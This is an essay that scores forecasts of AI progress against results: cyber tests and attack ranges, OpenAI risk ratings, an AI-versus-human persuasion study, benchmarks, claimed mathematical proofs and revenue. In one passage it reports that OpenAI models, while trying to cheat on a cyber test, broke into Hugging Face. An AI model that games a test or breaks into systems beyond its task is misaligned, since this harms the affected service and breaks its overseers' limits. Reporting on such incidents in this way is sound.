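AISI considers it unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. Two models are little evidence of a trend, and the test has become too easy to measure them well. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so for five. If a model never fails, the test can't show how long a task would have to be before it did.

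AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Results under this limit understate what models can do, but without it the models would succeed too often for AISI to calculate a task length at all. Few human timings exist for the six longest tasks, which may be easier or harder than their stated lengths suggest. The trend before these two models was fairly robust, since leaving out any one model keeps the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results on software tasks give a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

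AISI also tests models on simulated company networks, which it calls ranges. These have no active defences, and the model starts with access to the network. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one range, as Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed that range in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 had done so in three. The newer version also completed a second range, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

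With only ten attempts per model, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 26% to 88% for six successes and 7% to 65% for three, so the results do not establish which model is better. They do show that a forecaster who updates only when a company releases a new model can miss a real improvement.

None of this is strictly a missed forecast, because AISI states that its curve is not a prediction, and nobody appears to have published a forecast of its doubling times or range results beforehand. The closest may be *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which set out expectations for AI hacking ability in AI 2027, a scenario about fictional companies. Anyone who had extended AISI's November curve would have been too low by May, but that hypothetical forecast should be counted separately from forecasts people actually made.

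Remarks made after the event need the same caution. AISI observed in April that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. That describes how far models had come, but not whether people had expected it. In July 2026, OpenAI models trying to cheat on a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The day after OpenAI reported the break-in, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that benchmarks and expert assessments had already implied that models could do this. The argument is plausible, but it can't be scored as a forecast either, because it was made after the break-in.

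### From High to Critical

In February 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cyber capability, which it did as a precaution. It also rated its next models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, then in September designated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify as Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

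The only dated forecast for both the High and Critical levels seems to be on Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these cybersecurity risk levels* (2025), which opened in July 2025 and attracted one forecaster, who predicted 20 April 2026 for High and 23 April 2027 for Critical. If a precautionary rating counts, High came about ten weeks earlier than predicted and Critical almost eight months earlier. These errors are modest for a question that stays open until 2041, and one person's forecast is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

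Judging such questions only by the ones that have resolved would also be a mistake. On Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these self-improvement risk levels* (2025), 45 forecasters predicted that OpenAI would report High in December 2028 and Critical in September 2031. OpenAI does not appear to have reported either level, so these forecasts may still prove too early.

OpenAI itself gave some warning in December 2025, when it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' score on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. The warning came two months before the first High rating and was probably more useful to defenders than anything on a prediction platform. But OpenAI gave no probability, and its warning would not have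 been wrong if the next model had fallen short of High. OpenAI also decides the ratings, so outsiders who forecast them must predict how cautious the company will be as well as how capable its models are.

### Damage from real attacks

Forecasters have not obviously underestimated how soon AI would cause damage. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries before July 2026. The criteria were fairly loose, since using AI to write deceptive messages could count as AI-enabled and a two-hour outage could count as significant disruption. The 67 forecasters' final forecast was 4%, and no such attack occurred. This is only weak evidence of good judgment, because they made that forecast just before the deadline, when little time remained for an attack. Governments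 and security firms can also take months to attribute an attack to a state.

A Cybench score is only indirect evidence of real harm, such as a disrupted power grid. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) tries to connect test scores with harm through nine risk models. These estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. Some of the estimates come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The estimates cover the risk at a given score, not when AI models will reach that score.

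The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey begun in 2025, will provide a better test of damage forecasts. In May and June 2026, it asked about the losses from cybercrime that people report to the FBI, which rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress to 2030. The table's last column extends the growth rate from 2022 to 2025.

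| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Past growth continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

The experts expected smaller losses in 2031 than the trend implies, even if AI progress is rapid. They may be right, since losses cannot keep doubling every three years forever, and three years of growth is a short record. But if they are wrong as some Cybench respondents were, by not extending a trend, the figures for 2026 and 2028 should begin to show it.

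### Persuasion

In the AI Digest survey, the median respondent gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would rate a model High on persuasion by the end of 2025. Eight forecasters on the Metaculus question *OpenAI flags high AI persuasion risk by 2025* also gave 40%. Neither forecast can be checked, because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its rating system in April 2025. A company's rating is also a poor substitute for a forecast of when AI would out-persuade skilled people, and no such forecast seems to have been published.

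The answer was no later than June 2026. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed the position by text with either an AI or a person, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The table shows how many points each kind of human persuader moved them, compared with people who chatted about a neutral topic, and how many more points the AI moved them.

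| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still finished 4.1 points behind it.

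The AI won largely by writing more. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. A forecaster who had compared the AI's arguments with a debater's one at a time might reasonably have predicted a draw.

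In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase from talking to a professional canvasser. But the 95% interval for the canvassers' effect was 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the true ratio could well be nearer two.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating four and a half months later. As in the laboratory trial, a clear win on the test is a poor guide to the size of the effect in ordinary life. However, a campaign that reaches voters the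 day before an election would not need the effect to last.

### What cyber and persuasion add to the case

Cybench is real evidence that forecasters underestimated AI, and it is stronger because the respondents were enthusiastic about AI. A more sceptical group would probably have guessed lower. But it is only one test, and half of the error came from an outdated score. OpenAI's cyber ratings add little further evidence, because the same improvements in writing and running code probably explain both results. The AISI results and the persuasion study are striking measurements, but citing them as failed forecasts requires identifying who made the forecasts.

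The evidence from cyber attack and persuasion modestly supports the view that forecasters underestimate how quickly scores on self-contained problems will rise, as they did with MATH and the virology test. It does not support the broader view that forecasters underestimate AI's real-world effects. The only cyber forecast about such effects to resolve so far gave a low probability to an attack that did not happen.

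## 2025 to 2026: general panels and surveys scored against results

The cyber evidence comes mainly from one hacking test, and the biology evidence from one virology test and one laboratory trial. A panel that answers questions on many aspects of AI better shows whether forecasters expect too little in general. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) started such a panel, LEAP, in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who answer a new set of questions each month, including 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. FRI puts the same questions to about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Not everyone answers every time, and 277 experts responded for *Wave 2* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

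The experts' professions make little difference to their forecasts. FRI compared the expert groups on questions from the first three waves and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20. Experts and superforecasters also tend to agree, though the experts usually expect more progress where they differ. The public expects less progress than the experts on most questions.

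### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Most of the LEAP forecasts scorable so far are for the end of 2026. Scoring them early favors finding underestimates, as it does with arrival dates, because a record score can exceed a forecast months before the deadline, but nobody can show that a forecast was too high until the deadline arrives. The size of each miss is therefore more informative than the number of misses.

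LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) measures how many difficult programming problems a model can solve. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published these forecasts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. FRI concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

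The jump was smaller than it looks in percentages. The set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under FRI's post. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 therefore amounted to two solved problems. A model that could solve 14% of such problems would get five or more out of 15 about one time in 20, and testing several such models would make that result more likely. Still, the forecast was for the best score in the whole of 2026, and that score will now be at least 33%. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025. He may be using a different set of problems, since the platform changes them.

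The miss on FrontierMath is harder to attribute to a small test. The test consists of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, many of which could take a doctoral student days. Todd forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, faster than most of the panel expected. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Only 23% of LEAP's experts had expected models to nearly complete the test by the end of 2030.

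METR's 80% time horizon is the length of software task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes four times out of five. The record was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about it on 20 April 2026. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). This exceeded the public's median forecast and came close to the other two with more than seven months left in the year. The survey closed on 11 May, so a few respondents may have seen the result before they answered.

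These forecasts imply that the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December, doubling about every seven months, the average rate since 2019. If it doubled every 4.2 months, as METR's more recent results suggest, it would reach 6 hours by then. Todd forecast 6 hours and thinks this is on track.

The median expert's forecast of an 8-hour horizon in 2030 looks odd beside the experts' forecast for 2026. If the horizon were 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, it would reach 8 hours in 2030 by doubling only about once every three years. Medians from two separate questions need not be consistent, and some experts may have expected an obstacle to progress. But even if the horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach 8 hours by about September 2027. The superforecasters' median date of 2028 is much closer to that trend.

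Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' annualised revenue, which is usually calculated by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Revenue is a useful check on benchmark results because customers pay for work they find valuable and companies cannot train a model to score well on revenue. But revenue also depends on prices, marketing and how much computing power a company has to sell, so a forecast can be too low even if the forecaster judged the models correctly. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

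### Unsolved mathematics

In December 2024, AI Impacts, a research group that studies expert opinion on AI, surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd reports that their median forecast for when AI would solve a major unsolved problem in mathematics was about 2054. The survey's examples included the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions of which only one had been solved at the time.

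In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to another of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. Todd writes that AI "seems to have" solved it, but mathematicians have not formally validated the result and could take several years to do so. In October OpenAI released many more claimed solutions. Zvi, in the weekly AI newsletter issue *AI #189*, put the number at 90 of the top 500 open problems.

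A month later, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is also a Millennium problem. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic had reduced it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A computer check would catch a gap in the reasoning, but mathematicians must still confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis and not something easier. The report also comes from a commentator, not from mathematicians who have examined the proof.

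If any of the Millennium claims holds up, the researchers' median date was about 28 years too late. They may still have thought an early solution possible. Someone who expects a solution to be equally likely in every year, with a median date of 2054, gives it about a 4% chance of arriving by September 2026. Because the forecast was for an arrival date, only an early solution could have settled it by now. One event with a 4% chance is a moderate surprise. The hundreds of other claimed solutions strengthen the evidence that the forecast was too late, because they are hard to explain as one lucky proof, though they probably all reflect the same improvement in the models.

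LEAP's experts were closer, but their question was easier to satisfy. In August and September 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter gave at least 81%, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less. Todd gave only 7% for the period to December 2027. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did predict the progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called his forecast "pure fantasy". But so many public figures make predictions about AI that one of them was likely to be right.

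### A survey with every deadline behind it

The AI Digest survey of winter 2024–25 avoids the problem of early scoring because its questions were about the end of 2025. Its results are more favourable to forecasters. AI Futures Project staff judged the median forecasts about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern about AI.

On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in published software, respondents predicted 88%, but the best model scored 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They expected AI to become a more prominent public issue than it did, at least as measured by the poll AI Digest used.

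Enthusiasm about AI does not seem to explain the better benchmark forecasts. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, but they were no more accurate overall than respondents with later dates. A person's date for human-level AI also depends on how much they think a benchmark score means, so two people can agree about next year's scores while their dates are decades apart.

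Three AI Futures Project staff members finished 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. They did well relative to others partly because they expected less public concern, so they were not simply giving higher forecasts on every question. But the list includes only staff who agreed to share their names, so any who did badly could have stayed anonymous.

### How far reality has kept up with *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes superintelligent. Todd notes that it described its authors' single most likely course of events, which came earlier than their median dates, so they thought events would probably move more slowly.

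The forecasters behind AI 2027 graded their scenario by comparing real progress with its pace. If the scenario covers some amount of progress in eight months and reality takes ten, the pace is 80%. In February 2026 they put the pace at about 65%. Their worst benchmark miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where they had expected a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 and the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025 was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion against $18 billion, but its valuation was several months behind.

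The overall figure depends on how the AI Futures Project combines the measures. Averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which the project did not want to count so heavily.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%. It had also dropped older predictions, including those about mid-2025 benchmarks, so part of the increase may come from no longer counting the SWE-bench miss. Revenue was well ahead of the scenario by then. The scenario gives the largest AI company annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion. Zvi reports in *AI #190* that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion annualised, which fits Todd's figure.

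The scenario was too fast overall, though still closer to events than LEAP's experts were on LiveCodeBench Pro. The team behind it moved their dates later during 2025. Then, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, brought forward his median for AI that can replace human programmers from late 2029 to the middle of 2028.

A report from METR then led Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland to move their predicted dates earlier again. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that in November 2026 they estimated, from scores on well-specified tests, that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. If that is right, Kokotajlo and Lifland write in an update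 quoted in Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research is five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo had put the chance of such an acceleration at only about 4%. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher known for careful forecasts of AI progress, had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

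The five-month lead applies to only one measure and does not replace the 70% to 90% figure. In August the AI Futures Project found that measure much further behind schedule than the others, so much of the change probably comes from new information about Anthropic, not from three months of progress. METR's estimate is also imprecise. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and it attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. At the low end, AI would be speeding up progress by only about a quarter. Outsiders cannot narrow the range because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

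Data on ordinary work inside AI companies suggest slower progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* looks at the length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. From June to October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than METR's chart or *AI 2027* implied. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, so his result and METR's could both be correct.

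Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar contrast between easily checked tasks and ordinary work. Its author had expected AI to handle easily checked tasks about four times as long as METR's measurements imply, and now estimates around 20 times as long. For tasks picked at random from AI companies' work, the length AI can handle is two or three times shorter than on METR's tests. Scoring his forecasts only on easily checked tasks would show a large underestimate, but readers could infer little from that about how much of a company's daily work AI can do.

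### Later dates, company leaders and jobs

Metaculus forecasters have also moved to a later date on their question about when a single system will pass a short list of tests for "weakly general AI". In July 2026 the community's date was August 2028, later than it had been in 2025. This is a revised forecast rather than a result, and the date can slip because nobody has run the required tests. But it shows that forecasters have not all been reacting to surprises in the same direction.

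LEAP's panel, by contrast, raised its average forecast of AI's impact. FRI asked the panel twice, nine months apart, how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies, on a ten-level scale with electricity at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the average rose by 0.20 levels for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. Most people barely changed their answers, and 11% lowered them by more than a level.

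The leaders of AI companies have mostly erred by expecting too much. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. On most readings it did not. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and that prediction is still open. Todd considers the leaders only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when they predicted something within six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18. His rule is based on short forecasts, and the same threefold stretch would turn a five-year forecast into one of up to 15 years.

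Forecasts about the wider economy have held up better than those about test scores. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, says there has been none. Predicting almost no change took little foresight, and LEAP's main forecasts about jobs are for 2030. Its median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by then, compared with 6.8% if the past trend continued. But workers have taken up AI somewhat faster than expected. Todd reports that most forecasters predicted AI would assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

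### Who is keeping score

Todd's article of October 2026 is the broadest comparison of these forecasts with results, and he concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI. But he chose the questions himself, wrote the article after the surprises in mathematics, and scored some forecasts before their deadlines. He also scored his own five formal forecasts, and reports that three fell within his stated range and two were much too slow.

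His claim that superforecasters were among the slowest fits the 2022 tournament but is less convincing for LEAP, where their forecasts were usually similar to the experts'. Their forecasts for METR's time horizon were slightly higher than the experts'.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complains instead that summaries misrepresent what superforecasters think. In a February 2026 blog post, FRI called them "the most bullish group" on AI forecasting because their median date for AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the post left out the superforecasters' reasons. Many had argued that AI could beat the score without being the better forecaster, since the human score dates from 2024,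 many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, and testers enter several AI systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass by chance.

The complaint is partly fair, because someone who read only FRI's post could easily mistake the superforecasters' prediction about one test for a prediction that AI would soon replace them. But the post did say that people disagreed about the milestone's significance, and the superforecasters did give the earliest date. If AI passes the test in 2028, they will have been right about the date, but that won't mean they were "bullish" about AI's judgment.

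FRI had already corrected a more serious misreading in its first LEAP report, which said that experts gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. FRI had asked the experts what share of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario as the closest match to reality. An expert could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose it and still think the scenario had almost no chance of coming true, so the 23% cannot be scored as a probability in 2030. FRI changed the wording after readers pointed this out.

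The table shows the main forecasts and their results as of late November 2026. For questions about the end of the year, it uses the latest figures available.

| Forecaster group | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| Todd, as a LEAP member | Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September | Too low |
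| LEAP experts | METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May | Open, probably too low |
| LEAP superforecasters | METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May | Open, probably too low |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Too low |
| AI Impacts researchers | AI solves a major unsolved maths problem | About 2054 | Claimed in September 2026, not yet validated | Too late if the claim holds |
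| AI Digest respondents | Best Cybench score, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| AI Digest respondents | Best SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% | Too high |
| AI Digest respondents | Revenue of leading AI companies, 2025 | About half the outcome | About twice the forecast | Too low |
| AI Digest respondents | Public concern about AI, 2025 | Larger rise | Smaller than forecast | Too high |
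| *AI 2027* | Overall pace of progress to August 2026 | 100% | 70% to 90% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027* | Largest AI company's revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion | Too low |
| Metaculus community | Date of "weakly general AI" | August 2028, later than in 2025 | Open | Not yet known |
| AI company leaders | Various short-term predictions, as judged by Todd | Six months | Six to 18 months | Somewhat too fast |
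| Most forecasters | Effect on employment and GDP so far | Small | Small | About right |

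## Why so many forecasts ran slow, and what would have done better

Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on the virology test, Cybench and FrontierMath, but were about right on jobs and GDP. The proposed explanations for the low forecasts can all be true at once, since one person can start from an old score, project too little progress from it and then lower the answer out of caution. But they have different remedies, so it helps to know roughly how much each one explains.

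### Out-of-date knowledge of the models

A forecaster whose knowledge of AI is a year out of date will expect new capabilities about a year too late, even if she judges the pace of progress perfectly. Outdated knowledge was probably a large part of the error in the virology forecasts, because nobody had published any model's score, and it accounts for about half of the error on Cybench.

Outdated information causes larger forecasting errors when progress is fast. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, a forecaster using a year-old figure starts too low by a factor of 3.3. If it doubles every 4.2 months, as METR's more recent results suggest, the factor is 7.2.

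Some forecasters guessed too low even though they had the current record, so ignorance of current models can't explain their misses. The MATH record was public when Hypermind's forecasters made their forecasts in 2021. METR's record was also public when LEAP's experts forecast it in April 2026, and their median for the end of the year still looks too low.

### Straight lines through S-curves

AI models' scores on a test often follow an S-shaped curve. At first nearly every problem is too hard for the models, and the score barely moves. The score then climbs quickly as models start solving the many problems of middling difficulty, and it levels off when only the hardest or faulty ones remain. A forecaster who extends a straight line from the early, flat part will predict later scores that are much too low, even if the models improve at a steady rate.

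Todd traces some of his own misses to this. He had not fully appreciated that a jump from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, and much larger than one from 10% to 12%. A common way to measure such jumps is by the change in log-odds, which for a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)). A logistic S-curve becomes a straight line on this scale. Going from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log-odds, 10% to 20% adds 0.81, and 10% to 12% adds only 0.20. Todd's rule that doublings are equal in size is therefore about right for low scores, but it fails for high ones, since a score of 60% cannot double.

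Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, gives a worked example. The best score was about 5% in July 2025 and 48% in May 2026. A forecaster who wanted to predict September 2026 from those two points could have done it in two ways:

- On a straight line, the score rose 43 points in ten months, or 4.3 a month. Four more months add 17 points, which gives 65%.
- On the log-odds scale, 5% is −2.94 and 48% is −0.08, a rise of 0.286 a month. Four more months bring it to 1.07, which converts back to 74%.

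The actual score in September was 97.6%. The log-odds line removes 9 of the 32 points of error, so the wrong shape of curve explains a little over a quarter of this miss. For the score to rise from 48% to 97.6% in four months, its log-odds had to increase by about 0.95 a month, more than three times the earlier rate.

Some of that acceleration may not be real. Epoch AI, which runs the test, corrected the problem set in June 2026, between the second score and the third. A model gets no credit for a right answer when the official answer is wrong, so the May score may have been too low. If the May model would have scored 60% on the corrected set, and the July 2025 score stays at 5%, the log-odds line gives 85% for September. The test also has only about 40 problems, so solving one more or one fewer near the top of the scale moves the log-odds by about 0.7.

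The S-curve also flattens near the top, where a straight line will overshoot. That may be why the AI Digest respondents who predicted 88% on SWE-bench Verified were too high, since the best model reached 81%. A log-odds line through two points can also be badly wrong. Drawn through the MATH records of August 2021 and June 2022, it gives about 95% for June 2023, but the actual record was 69.6%. Using log-odds keeps a forecaster from dismissing early gains as tiny, but it doesn't show how fast scores will rise over the next year.

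### Expecting the slower trend to return

AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure the faster pace would last. Todd says his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, but that progress stayed on the new one. He also gave too little weight to further acceleration. By the end of 2025 he had corrected for this and for the S-curve, and he reports that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

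Averaging the old and new trends produces a much larger error over several years than over one. If the old doubling time is seven months and the new one is 4.2 months, a forecast halfway between the two trends on a log scale is about a third too low after one year and 70% too low after three. This mistake could therefore have distorted predicted dates in the 2030s far more than forecasts of the next year's scores.

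The mistake was reasonable, because a year of fast progress is a short record and unusually fast stretches often end. Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of LEAP's panel, so if he was halfway between the trends, many of the others were presumably close to the old one. The experts' forecast for METR's time horizon fits this, because it implied a doubling time of seven months, the average since 2019. But this explanation doesn't account for the misses of 2021 and 2022, which came before the trend changed.

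### The habit of betting on no change

Things usually stay as they are on the political questions that made superforecasters' reputations. Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*, on a tournament for AI forecasters in early 2026, found that 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No. The share is about 70% on Metaculus's main site. Metaculus even tells its own bots that "the world changes slowly most of the time".

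That is good advice about elections and borders but bad advice about AI records, which can only go up and which new models challenge every few weeks. Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, discusses the problem after conversations with FRI staff. Good forecasters usually start from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened before, and adjust it slightly. They usually do better than people who reason from one big idea. On AI the reverse may have been true, because the big idea that models improve predictably with more computing power and data has mostly been right.

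But the problem may have been which base rate forecasters chose, rather than their use of base rates. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 26 years since the prizes were announced, a rate of about 4% a year, so the 5% looks like that base rate with a small adjustment. Forecasters could instead have used the rate at which AI had recently passed mathematics tests it had failed a year earlier, and that base rate would have suggested a much higher probability.

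The habit can't fully explain the slow forecasts, because people who never learned it also expected these capabilities too late. The AI researchers whose median date for a major mathematical result was about 2054 had no training in geopolitical forecasting, and neither did most of the biologists in the virology survey. The habit has also sometimes helped superforecasters, who came closest to the result of the laboratory trial.

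Some of the experts Alexander describes argue that the misses from 2022 to 2026 need no explanation, because all AI capabilities are correlated and the misses might be one big failure, after which forecasts should return to normal. This argument holds for misses within a single round of forecasts. It is weaker across rounds, because forecasters started again each time from the latest scores and could have corrected their view of the pace. Some did, since Steinhardt and the Metaculus community were about right for 2023. Even one big failure would not imply that progress will now slow down. If forecasters underestimated the rate of progress, they should raise their estimate of it.

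### Hard for people, easy for models

Language models learn largely from text. Experts have written a great deal about mathematics and virology, but very little text explains how to do what a child does without thinking. Yet people tend to assume that AI will find things difficult in the same order as they do, with research mathematics and expert virology coming last. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), in which a forecaster reviews a set of predictions for the year, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 beat the children's video game Pokémon Red for the first time in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps. Four months later, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

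Todd says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, which is partly why he put the chance of a Millennium Prize problem being solved by the end of 2027 at 7%. Respondents to the virology survey may have made a related mistake by assuming that virologists would find the questions easy.

The evidence for this explanation is mostly anecdotal, because nobody has asked a panel to rank tasks by difficulty and then compared the ranking with its forecasts. But the explanation can account for errors in both directions, since the same habit should make people too optimistic about tasks that look simple, such as keeping cells alive in a dish.

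### Algorithmic progress and Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report was the most influential forecast of its time for human-level AI, and it put the most likely dates around the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* reviews what she got right and wrong. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train human-level AI, using a weighted average of five guesses, some of which start from the computing power of the human brain. She then estimated how fast the computation available to AI companies would grow. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, and her forecast depended on how long it would take to get from there to the required amount.

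This calculation depends on effective computation, which grows when companies buy more and better chips and when researchers find algorithms that get the same result from fewer operations. In 2025 John Crox checked a later version of the model against data from Epoch AI. Cotra had been close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. She had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but the later estimate was 200%.

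Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition, which found that by 2019 researchers could match a famous 2012 system with about one forty-fourth of the computation. The requirement had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate because researchers could work directly on that narrow test, and nobody could yet do so for human-level AI. On a log scale, her discount accounts for a little under a third of the gap between 30% and 200%. Most of the rest came from relying on that study. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy one.

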